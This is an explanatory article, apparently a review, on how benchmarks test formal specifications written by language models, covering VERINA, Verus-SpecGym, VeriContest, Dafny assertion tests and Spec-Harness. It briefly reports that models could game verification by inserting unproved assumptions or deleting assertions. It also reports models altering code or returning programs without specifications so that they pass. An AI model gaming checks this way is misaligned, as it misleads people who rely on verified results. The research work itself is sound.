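A hack with a valid input provides one test for the precondition and one for the postcondition. Suppose the array task were a Codeforces problem and one competitor's program removed the first element equal to s[k], instead of the element at position k. The program works on any array without repeated values. If an attacker tries [3,1,3] with k = 2, the program returns [1,3] instead of [3,1], and the input and wrong output become a negative test. With [3,1,4] and k = 2, the program returns the correct [3,1], so the failed attack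 becomes a positive test. With k = 3, the validator rejects the input, which is added to the suite as an invalid input. The official tests add more valid inputs and correct outputs but no negative cases.

Competitors write hacks against particular programs that have already passed ordinary tests, so the wrong outputs often come from edge cases. Agarwal and colleagues preferred human-written hacks partly because Sinha and colleagues had found in 2025 that language models struggled to find inputs that break almost-correct programs.

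Codeforces stores its tests as text, which the evaluator has to convert into typed values. For the array task, the text might be "5", then "1 2 3 4 5", then "2", which must become an array s and a number k. If the conversion dropped the last element of s, the suite would contain the wrong case. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a coding agent write two programs for each problem, a parser R that turns text into values and a printer P that turns the values back into text. For every test t they kept, P(R(t)) had to equal t exactly. If it didn't, the agent revised its programs, or the researchers discarded the attempt.

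This round-trip check shows that the conversion loses nothing, but not that the values have the right meaning. If the parser subtracted 1 from k and the printer added it back, the text would come out unchanged and every test would have the wrong k. The same agent writes both programs, so it could make matching mistakes in them.

The researchers began with about 10,000 problems. They dropped those from early contests, which had no hacks, and those that use floating-point numbers, which Verus can't reason about. They also removed duplicate tests and any that Codeforces displays only in part. A problem needed at least five cases in each group to stay in, and they capped each group at 200. The 581 problems in the final benchmark have these numbers of cases:

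| Group | Mean per problem | Median per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 80 | 97 |
| Invalid inputs | 21 | 12 |
| Correct outputs | 78 | 93 |
| Wrong outputs | 55 | 29 |

Researchers don't have to write hacks themselves, but hacks exist only for contest problems that people have already tried to solve, so a company writing a new function has none to test it with.

### Writing cases from the requirement

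A new function may have only an English description to start from. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) studied whether a language model could write good test cases from that alone. They used Alloy, a language for specifying structures, such as a university's people, courses and enrolments. An Alloy specification of this kind is a formula about one structure and has no separate output, so its tests work like those for a precondition. A positive test is a complete structure that satisfies the requirement, and a negative test is one that violates it.

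One requirement in the study is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a positive test in which a student takes a course, and a negative test in which a professor who isn't a student takes two. The negative test catches the wrong formula "every student is enrolled in some course", because that formula accepts it. Neither test catches the most common mistake students made when writing the formula, "no professor is enrolled in a course". That formula is too strong because the model lets a person be both a professor and a student. Catching it requires another positive test, in which such a person takes a course.

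The wrong specifications came from Alloy4Fun, a website where students practise Alloy and have their answers checked against a hidden reference specification. Cunha and Macedo chose four exercises with 43 requirements in total. They grouped the students' wrong answers by logical equivalence, so formulas with the same meaning counted once. In the exercise about courses, this left an average of 137 different wrong specifications per requirement.

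Cunha and Macedo gave GPT-5 each requirement and the declarations of the structure, but no formula for the requirement, and asked for three positive and three negative tests. When the prompt included five example tests, 247 of the 258 tests were valid, meaning that they ran, obeyed the exercise's earlier requirements and had the right label. The 258 tests cost $3.56, or about 1.4 cents each. Without examples, only 118 were valid, mostly because GPT-5 got Alloy's syntax wrong.

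To find out how many wrong specifications the tests could expose, Cunha and Macedo varied the size of the suite. They counted only the requirements for which every test was valid:

| Tests of each kind | Requirements counted, out of 43 | Average share of wrong specifications undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 38.10% |
| 2 | 34 | 17.02% |
| 3 | 36 | 9.90% |
| 4 | 35 | 7.45% |
| 5 | 35 | 6.43% |

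On average, ten tests per requirement caught about 94% of the wrong specifications. This figure excludes the requirements on which GPT-5 made a mistake, and people may misunderstand those same requirements. The ten tests caught every wrong specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements. An exhaustive search showed that, for most requirements, two positive and two negative tests could have caught all the wrong specifications, but choosing those four tests requires knowing the wrong specifications in advance.

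### When the label is wrong

Across three runs with six tests per requirement, GPT-5 wrote 774 tests, of which 30 were invalid. Eleven had syntax errors, which Alloy reports automatically, and five broke an earlier requirement. The other 14 had the wrong label, and 13 of those were negative tests. Cunha and Macedo could identify the mislabeled tests only because they had the reference specifications, which someone writing a new specification wouldn't have.

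Nine of the 13 came from a single requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but the reference specification counts two professors as colleagues only if they teach a course together. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all three runs and got every negative test for this requirement wrong. Many students misread the word the same way. Running the model again or asking for more tests would probably not have helped.

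If a model makes the same mistake in a contract and in its tests, the contract will pass the tests even though both are wrong. A person can still catch the error by deciding whether one concrete case should be allowed, such as a professor taking a course taught by another professor. Judging a case like this is usually easier than reading the formula.

Mechanical methods avoid errors from misreading English, but they can label a correct output as wrong when a problem has more than one correct answer. Suppose the task is to find any position of the number 3 in [3,2,1,3], and the reference program returns 0. A mutant that searches from the right returns 3, which is also correct. Xie and colleagues treat any output that differs from the reference output as wrong, so their procedure would turn this one into a negative test. The evaluator would then mark a correct postcondition as too weak for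 accepting the output, and would pass an incorrect postcondition that requires the first position.

This issue affects at most 92 of the 1,006 problems in VeriContest. When Xie and colleagues selected problems for a shorter version of the benchmark, they removed 92 using four filters, one of which excluded problems that need a special program to check the output. But a wrong label in one of these problems could damage the reference contract itself. If a postcondition accepts a negative test, Xie and colleagues send the postcondition back to the coding agent for revision. If the test is mislabeled, the revision can make a correct postcondition too strong. The reference program may still satisfy the new version, and the positive tests come from that same program, so only a human reviewer would be likely to notice the error.

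For problems with several right answers, Codeforces uses checkers that judge an answer without comparing it with a stored one. One such problem in Verus-SpecGym asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, and competitors may print any of the best choices. Agarwal and colleagues can use the checker's verdict on these answers. But somebody has to write a checker for each problem, and it must correctly judge every answer that a program might give.

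Positive tests have a similar weakness, because their outputs come from a reference program that may be wrong. If the array program removed the element after position k, the positive test for [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2 would have the output [1,2,3,5]. The correct three-clause postcondition would reject that output, and the evaluator would wrongly mark the postcondition as too strong. Xie and colleagues guard against this by submitting every reference program to the contest site's judge. Their Verus proofs are weaker evidence that the programs are correct, because the proofs rely on the contract that the tests are supposed to check.

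### Why invalid inputs are scarce

Of the three benchmarks, only Verus-SpecGym has several invalid inputs for every problem, and they are still its smallest group of tests. VeriContest has none. VERINA has a median of 12 negative tests per problem, counting both wrong outputs and invalid inputs, and most are wrong outputs. Among the first 19 problems in its Hugging Face dataset, 12 have no invalid inputs, 6 have one, and 1 has four.

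Often there is no invalid input. Any integer can be tripled, so the precondition for the tripling task is "true", as it is for at least 8 of the 12 problems without invalid inputs. Input types also rule out some invalid values before the precondition applies. In the array task, k is a natural number, so a test can't contain k = −1. Agarwal and colleagues discarded hacks with malformed text for a similar reason. If an input has "hello" where a number should be, the parser fails before the precondition can be checked. They kept well-formed inputs that break a rule of the problem, such as a stick of length −1, or a set of sticks that can't form a rectangle when the problem requires that they can.

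Randomly changing a valid input rarely makes it invalid, even when invalid inputs exist. For example, if the input is [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2, replacing any element with another integer leaves it valid. The input becomes invalid only if k rises to at least 5 or the array shrinks to two elements or fewer. By contrast, any change to the correct output makes it wrong.

Running a program can't show whether an input is valid, because a program may do anything on an invalid one. The valid or invalid label has to come from a validator, a trusted precondition or a person. Codeforces is unusual in having a validator for each problem, as well as competitors who sometimes submit inputs that break the rules.

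A few invalid inputs may not be enough to expose a faulty precondition, because they need to be close to the boundary it gets wrong. The case k = 5 on a five-element array exposes the too-weak precondition k < size(s) + 1. But Ye and colleagues use the array [1] with k = 2 in a sample evaluation script for the same task. The faulty precondition correctly rejects this input, because 2 < 2 is false, so the script would not reveal the error. Another VERINA problem is to swap the elements at positions i and j. Its only invalid input has i = −1, so a precondition that required only i ≥ 0 would pass, even though it allows positions beyond the end of the array.

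Xie and colleagues deliberately left out invalid inputs, arguing that preconditions are simple enough for people to check by reading. Their review mostly supports this. Two experts agreed on 993 of the 1,006 preconditions. All 13 disputed preconditions needed correction, and the review found 14 faulty ones in total. Verified generators could also produce invalid inputs if each input had to violate the expert-reviewed precondition, but any error in that precondition would then carry over into the labels.

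The shortage of invalid inputs does less harm than a shortage of wrong outputs would, because a precondition that is too weak usually makes the proof of a correct program fail, while a postcondition that is too weak does not.

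## Running a specification on a test case

Once a test case has a label, the evaluator still has to check whether the model's specification accepts it. This can be hard because a specification is a formula rather than a list of instructions. Checking k < size(s) takes one comparison, but many postconditions contain "for every" or "there exists", which in Lean or Verus can range over infinitely many values.

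The array postcondition has two "for every" clauses and is still easy to compute, because each covers a limited range of positions. Take the wrong output [1,2,4,4] for [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2:

- Length: the output has 4 elements, and 5 − 1 = 4, so this clause is true.
- Before k: result[0] and s[0] are both 1, and result[1] and s[1] are both 2, so this clause is true.
- From k on: result[2] and s[3] are both 4, but result[3] is 4 and s[4] is 5, so this clause is false.

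One clause is false, so the postcondition rejects the output. With the correct output [1,2,4,5], the same five comparisons all succeed.

A verifier normally reasons about a formula for all inputs at once instead of evaluating it on a single test case, and Verus leaves specifications out of the compiled program. VERINA, Verus-SpecGym and VeriContest therefore each had to build an evaluator that takes a formula and a test case and returns a verdict.

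### Deciding and searching in Lean

In VERINA, Ye and colleagues turn each case into a claim that the model's condition gives the right verdict on it, such as "the postcondition rejects [1,2,4,4]". The evaluator then works as follows:

1. It puts the values from the case into the claim.
2. It asks Lean to decide the claim. Lean looks for a procedure that can compute the truth of a formula of this form and, if there is one, runs it.
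3. If Lean has no such procedure, the evaluator simplifies the claim and gives it to plausible, a Lean tool that searches for counterexamples. Plausible tries 1,000 random choices of values for the variables that remain.
4. The evaluator does the same with the negation of the claim and keeps the more accurate of the two results.
5. If neither attempt gives a usable result, the verdict is unknown.

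The array postcondition needs only the first two steps. In Lean, the clause for elements before k formally covers every natural number i, with i < k as a condition. For clauses of this form, Lean checks only the values below k.

The search would become necessary if a model added the clause "for every integer v, v occurs in the result at most as often as in s" to the postcondition. Any correct output satisfies this clause, but Lean can't check every integer one by one. On the wrong output [2,2,4,5], v = 2 is a counterexample because 2 occurs twice in the result and once in s. A random search over small integers will probably find it. On the wrong output [1,2,4,5000], the only counterexample is v = 5000, which the search would probably miss because VERINA's settings include a size limit of 100.

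A counterexample from `plausible` disproves a claim, but failing to find one in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove the claim. Checking the negation helps because a counterexample to "the postcondition rejects this case" proves that the postcondition accepts it.

### How unknown verdicts affect a score

An unknown verdict could stand for a right condition or a wrong one. Ye and colleagues therefore give each model a range. The lower bound treats every unknown as a failure, and the upper bound treats every unknown as a pass. These are their results for whether a model's postcondition accepts the correct outputs, as percentages of all attempts:

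| Model | Does not compile | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3 | 28.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 28.2–29.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 43.1–57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 47.5 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 47.5–58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 30.6 | 48.2 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 48.2–67.8 |
| o4-mini | 22.7 | 55.6 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 55.6–74.6 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern matters more than the scores. For o4-mini, unknown verdicts are seven times as common as failures, and 95% of the postconditions with a definite verdict passed. If the unknown ones were correct at the same rate, o4-mini's true score would be about 74%, near the top of its range. But the unknown postconditions are the complicated ones, where a model may well make more mistakes.

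Some models also can't be ranked from these ranges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 have nearly the same lower bound, but Claude's upper bound is more than nine points higher. Claude could be as much as 20 points ahead or 10 points behind.

Ye and colleagues describe the unknown rates as relatively low across most of their evaluations, which is fair for preconditions, where the highest rate is 8.5%. They also observe that more capable models tend to write postconditions with more complicated logic, which produces more unknowns. The evaluator is therefore less informative about these models, whose specifications people are most likely to use.

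### Proving and compiling in Verus

Agarwal and colleagues built their evaluator for Verus-SpecGym around the verifier, with execution as a fallback:

1. The evaluator writes the case into a Verus file as concrete values and asks Verus to prove that the specification accepts it.
2. In a second file, it asks Verus to prove that the specification rejects the case.
3. If both proofs fail, it compiles the specification into a Rust function and runs that function on the case.
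4. If the function returns true, the specification accepts the case, and if it returns false, the specification rejects it. A crash, a timeout or a lack of memory leaves the verdict unknown.

A verifier can fail to prove something about only five numbers because its solver doesn't check every position in an array, as a loop would. The solver chooses which values of i to try by matching patterns in the formula, and it can stop without trying i = 3, the only position that shows [1,2,4,4] to be wrong. The agent that writes the specification may add lemmas to help Verus, but it has to write them without seeing most of the test cases.

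The compiling step relies on a Verus feature called exec_spec, which turns a "for every" clause into a loop. For the array clause about elements before k, the loop would amount to this:

```
accept = true
i = 0
while i < k:
    if result[i] != s[i]:
        accept = false
        break
    i = i + 1
```

A "there exists" clause becomes a similar loop that stops at the first value that satisfies the condition. Both loops need a starting value and an end.

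The original exec_spec could handle numbers, strings, booleans and characters, but it could only take a sequence's length or look up an element. A "for every" or "there exists" could have only one variable. Agarwal and colleagues found this too limited for Codeforces problems, so they added sets, maps and multisets (sets that allow repeated values), along with more sequence operations, such as slicing. They also allowed several variables at once, where the limits of a later variable can depend on an earlier one. This is enough to express that an array is sorted: for every i and j with 0 ≤ i < size(s) and i < j < size(s), s[i] ≤ s[j].

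exec_spec still requires each variable in a "for every" or "there exists" to be a character or one of Rust's fixed-size integers, with a lower and an upper limit. Specifications often use Verus's mathematical integer types, which have no size limit, but exec_spec doesn't accept them as function arguments or as fields in a data structure.

Originally, exec_spec also produced a proof that the compiled function matched the logical formula. Agarwal and colleagues made a version that produces the same Rust code without the proof. A verified program needs the proof if it calls the compiled function, but in a test the proof only adds another way to fail, since the solver may fail to complete it even when the code is fine.

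The dropped proof would have ruled out infinite loops and arithmetic overflow, which can now prevent a test from producing a verdict. Suppose a precondition requires the product of two 64-bit integers to be positive, and a test sets both to 10 billion. In logic, the product is 10²⁰, but the largest signed 64-bit integer is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, so the compiled function overflows. Rust then stops the program with an error, and the evaluator gets no verdict. That is better than a wrong verdict, but a specification passes Verus-SpecGym only if every case gets the right one. An unknown result therefore counts against the specification, as in the lower bound of VERINA's range.

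For the specifications that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote, running the compiled code gave a verdict on a large share of the postcondition cases, more than the symbolic proofs did. The proofs did better on preconditions, especially on valid inputs, because many preconditions only limit the size of a number or an array. Misu and colleagues check Java specifications on concrete cases using only a solver, without running the program. In Verus-SpecGym, that approach would have left many postconditions without a verdict.

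### Translating postconditions for VeriContest

Xie and colleagues looked for mistakes in their own reference specifications by running them. Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a Verus postcondition into a Rust program and runs it on the wrong outputs in VeriContest. It could translate 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, or 85%. Sixty of the translated postconditions accepted at least one wrong output.

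All 60 had already been through expert review. At least two people had compared each specification with the problem description, spending about seven minutes per problem on average, and had found 45 faulty specifications. Verus and the contest site's judge couldn't have revealed the rest, because a correct program passes both even if its postcondition is too weak.

One of the 60 was the early postcondition for LeetCode 34, which accepted [−9,−8] as the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. Suppose the array is [5,7,7,8] and the number is 7. The correct answer is [1,2], but [−9,−8] satisfies every clause:

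| Clause | Why [−9,−8] satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The answer has two entries | It does |
| If 7 is absent, both entries are −1 | 7 is present |
| If the first entry is −1, 7 is absent | The first entry is −9 |
| If an entry is 0 or more, it is the correct first or last position of 7 | Both entries are negative |
| Either both entries are −1 or neither is | Neither is |

Each clause is correct, but together they constrain an entry only if it is −1 or at least 0, so they allow any other negative number. A reader could miss this because the clauses seem to cover both a number that is present and one that is absent. A reader who knows that positions are never negative is also unlikely to think of −9. The mutation tools don't use that knowledge, and they produced −9. Adding two clauses that rule out such numbers fixed the postcondition.

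The other 152 postconditions went back to human reviewers, who found 13 more that were too weak. Two reviewers judged each postcondition independently and at first disagreed on 21. After discussion, they concluded that 10 of those 21 were too weak, so they had agreed from the start on only 3 of the 13.

Reviewers can disagree about mistakes like the one in a specification for LeetCode 1276. The task is to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices by making two kinds of burger, and to return an empty list if that is impossible. The original postcondition required that if the answer has two entries, a solution exists, but it did not require the converse. It therefore accepted an empty list for 16 tomato slices and 7 cheese slices, although one large burger and six small ones use them up. Xie and colleagues replaced "if" with "if and only if".

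The share of faulty postconditions was similar in both groups, 7.0% with Post2Exe and 8.6% by hand. The postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't translate belong to harder problems, which may have had more faults to find, so the similar shares don't show that the two methods are equally good at finding faults.

Post2Exe also scores the postconditions that models write for VeriContest. When it can't translate a postcondition, experts compare that postcondition with the reference by hand. The final score therefore contains no unknowns, but every new model adds to the experts' work.

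### A postcondition that can't be run

The clearest example of an untestable specification comes from o4-mini's work on VERINA. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A subsequence is what remains after deleting any number of elements without changing the order of the rest. For [3,1,2], the longest increasing subsequence is [1,2], so the answer is 2. The postcondition that o4-mini wrote has two parts:

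- For every list t of integers, if t is an increasing subsequence of the input, then the length of t is at most the result.
- There exists a list t of integers that is an increasing subsequence of the input and whose length equals the result.

This follows the ordinary definition closely and is easy for a person to read. But both parts cover all lists of integers, of any length. Ye and colleagues report that Lean can't decide the formula and `plausible` can't test it, so the verdict is unknown.

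Better random sampling wouldn't solve the problem. Rejecting the wrong answer 1 would require finding [1,2], the only increasing subsequence of [3,1,2] with more than one element. Rejecting the wrong answer 3 would require showing that no list satisfies the second part, and accepting the correct answer would require showing that no list breaks the first part. No number of samples can show either.

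The tools for Verus have the same limitation. In exec_spec, a variable after "for every" can't be a sequence. Post2Exe doesn't support such variables either, according to Xie and colleagues.

Only the subsequences of the input matter when checking the answer, and [3,1,2] has eight of them, including the empty list. If the postcondition said "for every t in the list of subsequences of the input", it would mean the same thing, and an evaluator could check all eight. This only works for short inputs, because there are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose which elements of a 40-element list to keep.

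### The bias towards executable specifications

When an evaluator runs specifications, a model's score can depend on how it writes a condition as well as on what the condition means. For example, a model can specify that an array s is sorted by requiring s[i] ≤ s[j] for every pair of positions i < j, or only for neighboring positions. These conditions are equivalent, but on a sorted array of 200,000 elements, checking neighbors takes 199,999 comparisons and checking all pairs takes about 20 billion, which could exceed the time limit. In a proof, the all-pairs version is often more convenient, because with the neighbor version the solver would need induction to compare elements that are far apart.

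A longest-increasing-subsequence postcondition that runs quickly on long lists would have to compute the answer, for example by finding the longest increasing subsequence that ends at each position. The reader would then have to check an algorithm, as with the recursive contract for counting distinct values.

Some specifications in Verus-SpecGym compute the correct answer and compare it with the program's output. For example, one problem asks for the number of points with integer coordinates that lie inside at least one of several circles. exec_spec doesn't support building a set from a condition, so a specification can't just define the set of such points and take its size. Instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that sorts and merges horizontal intervals and adds up their lengths, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one that adds up vertical columns of points.

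Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to write specifications that could run, keeping them "exec-friendly" and avoiding the unbounded integer types inside "for every" and "there exists". They also gave the models the exec_spec documentation and the evaluator's source code. This is fair to the models, but the benchmark therefore measures both how well a model understands the problem and how well it stays within a subset of Verus. Compile and syntax errors don't show whether a model understood the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 245 of the 581 problems, and for 54 of those its specification didn't compile. The weaker open-source models had compile or syntax errors in a much larger share of cases.

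For at least 86% of the problems, at least one model wrote a specification that exec_spec could handle and that passed every test. This is good evidence, as Agarwal and colleagues argue, that exec_spec covers enough of the language for most of their problems. But the result is limited to contest problems chosen partly because their data fit the tool, and it doesn't show how natural the specifications were.

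VeriContest has better evidence about which problems an executable test leaves out, because the experts wrote or reviewed its postconditions without having to make them executable. The share that Post2Exe can't translate rises with difficulty:

| Source and difficulty | Postconditions that Post2Exe can't translate |
|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 5.3% |
| LeetCode, medium | 12.3% |
| LeetCode, hard | 18.0% |
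| Codeforces, rated up to 1,300 | 27% |
| Codeforces, rated 1,400 or more | 41% |

If Xie and colleagues had dropped the problems that Post2Exe couldn't handle, the benchmark would have become easier, and a model's average score would probably have gone up. Having people review these postconditions avoids this, but it means that the hardest specifications more often depend on human judgment alone, and people had already missed 60 faults in the rest.

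Another option is to replace execution with a stronger prover. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of conditions for Python programs, argues that many of the conditions are too complex for automatic provers and evaluates them on test cases instead. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) has a language model write the proofs, but a failed proof can then mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover is too weak. To choose a prover, the researchers had several models attempt proofs about specifications that people had written and carefully reviewed, and kept the model that succeeded most often. Even on those specifications, the models fell well short of reliable proving.

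A proof about a single test case can be much easier than a proof about every input. For example, [3,1,2] has no increasing subsequence with more than two elements, because the only subsequence that long is the whole list, which isn't increasing. A model that can turn this argument into a Lean proof could settle a case that testing 1,000 random lists can't. If the model fails, the verdict is still unknown.

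## Giving test cases and faulty programs to the verifier

A test case can also go to the verifier as a small program to prove. In Dafny, the first positive test for the array task would look like this:

```
method TestRemove() {
  var result := Remove([1,2,3,4,5], 2);
  assert result == [1,2,4,5];
}
```

Dafny tries to prove that the assertion always holds, without running the method. When it reaches the call to Remove, it uses only Remove's contract, not its code, so the proof tests the contract.

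### What the assertion requires of a contract

Dafny handles the test in three steps:

1. It has to prove that the precondition is true for [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2.
2. It treats the result as an unknown sequence that satisfies the postcondition.
3. It has to prove that this unknown sequence can only be [1,2,4,5].

The proof from the three correct clauses is short. The length clause gives the result four elements. The clause for elements before k sets the first two to 1 and 2, and the clause for elements from k on sets the last two to 4 and 5, so the result can only be [1, 2, 4, 5].

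For an input i with the correct output o, the test as a whole amounts to this:

P̂(i) is true, and for every y, if Q̂(i, y) is true, then y = o.

Running the postcondition on the same case evaluates Q̂(i, o) for only one output. If the third clause is missing, the weakened postcondition is still true of [1,2,4,5], so it passes the positive test when run, and only a wrong output such as [1,2,4,4] exposes the error. The assertion fails without being given a wrong output, because the weakened postcondition also allows [1,2,900,−7]. With the assertion, one positive test checks the postcondition against every possible wrong output for that input.

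An assertion of this kind would have caught the VeriContest postcondition that accepted [−9,−8] as the first and last positions of 7 in [5,7,7,8]. "Assert result == [1,2]" fails under that postcondition, and the person writing the assertion doesn't have to think of [−9,−8] as a possible wrong answer.

However, the assertion doesn't check that the contract accepts the correct output. If no output satisfies Q̂, the statement about every y is vacuously true. The too-strong contract that forbids s[k] in the result allows no output for [1,3,3] and k = 1, so Dafny could prove that the result is [1,3] and also that it is [99].

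This problem does not arise if Dafny has also verified Remove's code against the contract. The program's output then satisfies Q̂, and the passed assertion shows that only o can, so the program returns o and o satisfies Q̂. If the function has no verified code yet, the assertion may pass only because the contract contradicts itself.

The call also tests the precondition. If the precondition is too strong, such as k < size(s) − 1, Dafny can't prove it for k = 4, and the test fails. A call with k = 5 should fail, so if it verifies, the precondition is too weak.

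### Several correct answers

A correct contract can fail a test. If the task is to find any position of a number, the contract must allow both 0 and 3 for the number 3 in [3,2,1,3], so the test "assert index == 0" fails.

Faria and colleagues use this example in their study of contracts for Dafny programs and write the test as "assert index == 0 || index == 3", where the two bars mean "or". The test writer has to list every correct answer for the chosen input. That is easy for a four-element array but not for a task with thousands of correct answers.

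The looser assertion also misses an error. If a contract requires the first occurrence, the answer must be 0, which satisfies "0 or 3", so the test passes. To catch this, Faria and colleagues add statements that Dafny should fail to prove, including "assert index == 0" and "assert index == 3", and mark them "invalid". If Dafny can prove either one, the contract is too strong. They test invalid inputs the same way. Dafny should reject a call to binary search on the unsorted array [2,1], because the precondition requires a sorted array.

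### When a proof fails

A successful proof establishes the claim being checked, but a failed one may mean only that the solver failed to find a step. For example, Dafny needs the hint `10 % 2 == 0` before it can prove that a primality test returns false for 10. More than half of the programs in the study needed hints beyond contracts and loop invariants, and the test code needed them most.

The two kinds of test therefore give reliable evidence in opposite directions:

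| Test | If the proof succeeds | If the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion of the correct answer | The contract allows no other answer | The contract is wrong, or the solver missed the proof |
| Statement marked invalid | The contract is wrong | The contract may be right, or the solver missed the proof |

A failed assertion prompts somebody to investigate, but a negative test passes when the verifier fails to prove an invalid statement. If a bad contract makes that statement provable and the solver is too weak to find the proof, the test still passes and the bad contract goes unnoticed.

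### A study of 110 programs

Faria and colleagues removed the contracts, loop invariants and hints from 110 Dafny programs with English descriptions, but kept the code and the assertions about its results. A language model had to restore enough of the missing material for Dafny to verify the code and the assertions.

They tried two methods. In one, the model made up to five independent attempts. In the other, it made one attempt and then up to nine repairs, each time with Dafny's error messages:

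| Model | Solved with independent attempts | Solved with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 43.6% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together | 57.3% | 98.2% |

The last row represents success on 108 of the 110 programs, with an average of two attempts per program. The two failures were modular exponentiation and prime factorization, whose expert solutions needed 4 and 10 lemmas, respectively.

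These rates measure proof writing as much as contract writing. Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, in which each additional hint in the expert solution cut the odds of success by about 44% and each additional line of annotation cut them by about 5%. The LLMs could also have cheated by inserting an unproved assumption or deleting an assertion. The repair prompt forbade this, but Faria and colleagues still recommend that a person inspect the results.

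To see what the assertions contributed, they examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out syntax errors and timeouts. In 7 of them, Dafny had verified the code and only the tests failed, because a postcondition was weak or missing. One was the linear search contract that allowed results below −1. It failed every test in its suite, even the search for a number that occurs only once, because the contract always allowed a result such as −5.

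The original assertions missed the four contracts that did not match the experts' versions, but statements marked invalid can catch errors of those kinds. After a successful verification, the researchers activated those statements one at a time and ran Dafny again. If a statement verified, they sent the model an error message and asked for a new solution. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts, but the researchers already knew which four were wrong. The result therefore shows that a model can repair such a fault once a test exposes it, but gives little evidence of how often somebody would have written the right test beforehand.

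### Fixing the output as well as the input

Testing a specification by proof is an older idea than these models. The workshop paper *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) proposed unit tests for specifications, in which each test is a small proof written by hand. The same researchers' framework, *IronSpec* (2024), combined these tests with automatic checks and helped find ten specification bugs in six real verified systems.

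Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, automated the tests and applied them to contracts that GPT-4 had written. The method replaces the function's code with statements that set the input to i and the output to o, then has Dafny try to prove the postcondition. This is equivalent to running the postcondition on that pair, but it also works for some formulas that can't be run. The tool then replaces o with up to five wrong outputs, each of which should make the proof fail. The score is the share of wrong outputs that do.

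One contract was for a method that returns the elements two arrays have in common. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected result is [4,5]. The postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but didn't require the result to contain every shared element, so Dafny also verified the wrong outputs [4] and [5]. The contract scored 0.6, although people had labeled it strong, the best grade available.

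Lahiri considered the stricter test, in which the postcondition must force the output to equal o, but rejected it. The result is only yes or no, so a postcondition that rules out nearly every wrong output scores the same as an empty one. The test also fails correct contracts that allow several answers. For example, the shared elements could reasonably be returned as [5,4].

The tool could handle 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection. Its scores agreed with the human labels for most of them, and some of the disagreements were human errors. Besides the shared-elements contract, at least two others with the top grade were too weak. In a few cases the contract was right but the test contained a mistake, such as the cube of 5 copied as 25.

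Lahiri's score counts a failed proof as a rejection, although a verifier can fail to prove that a postcondition accepts an output even when it does. Lahiri argued that the risk was small. The tool tries wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved that the postcondition accepts all the correct ones, and the two proofs differ in a single value, so a solver that found the first proof should usually find the second if it exists. Lahiri called this a conjecture, and it is less certain for some postconditions. To show that 97 is prime, for instance, the solver has to try every possible divisor up to 96. If it fails to complete the proof for a wrong output that the postcondition accepts, the tool counts that output as rejected and scores a weak postcondition too highly.

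Spec-Harness, the tool for Java contracts in *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026), avoids the conjecture. For each case, it uses the OpenJML verifier to attempt two proofs, one that the condition accepts the case and one that the condition rejects it, much as Verus-SpecGym does before it falls back on running the code. Every accept or reject verdict therefore has a proof behind it. If neither attempt succeeds within 300 seconds, the tool marks the case as unknown and leaves it out of the score.

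Spec-Harness also tests preconditions, which Lahiri's tool did not. It gives each contract four scores, one for each way a contract can be wrong:

| Score | Cases | Error that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs accepted | Inputs on which the reference program returns normally | Precondition too strong |
| Invalid inputs rejected | Inputs on which it crashes or times out | Precondition too weak |
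| Correct outputs accepted | The reference program's outputs | Postcondition too strong |
| Wrong outputs rejected | Up to five changed versions of each output | Postcondition too weak |

The separate scores matter for repair because they show whether the precondition needs to be weakened or the postcondition strengthened. Running a program produces the labels, so they require no human work. But an input that the user meant to exclude is labeled valid if the program happens to handle it.

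### What Spec-Harness found in verified contracts

Misu and colleagues applied the tool to 14,934 contracts that OpenJML had already accepted. Six language models wrote most of them using eleven prompts, and two older programs produced the rest. The tasks came from two benchmarks with 782 Java methods in total.

Of the contracts, 25.7% got zero on all four scores because they had no postcondition or because the model had changed the Java code. In 1,888 cases the model had returned the original program without adding any specification, so OpenJML found no errors.

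Misu and colleagues then counted how many contracts passed at least three quarters of the decided cases. For correct outputs, 65.2% did. Most of the others had received an automatic zero, which is why the share is low even though a verifier had accepted all the contracts. For wrong outputs, 40.1% reached the threshold, and 35.6% reached it for both. The rest, nearly two thirds of the verified contracts, had a postcondition that was missing, clearly faulty or impossible for the tool to evaluate, or came with altered code.

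The older program Houdini shows that contracts can pass verification and still be poor. It starts with a large set of candidate clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes. OpenJML accepted its contracts for 94.2% of the tasks in one benchmark, more than for any language model. But a verifier assumes that preconditions hold and never refutes them, so Houdini kept them all, including ones that contradict each other. In 90.7% of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Almost none of its contracts reached the threshold on both postcondition scores.

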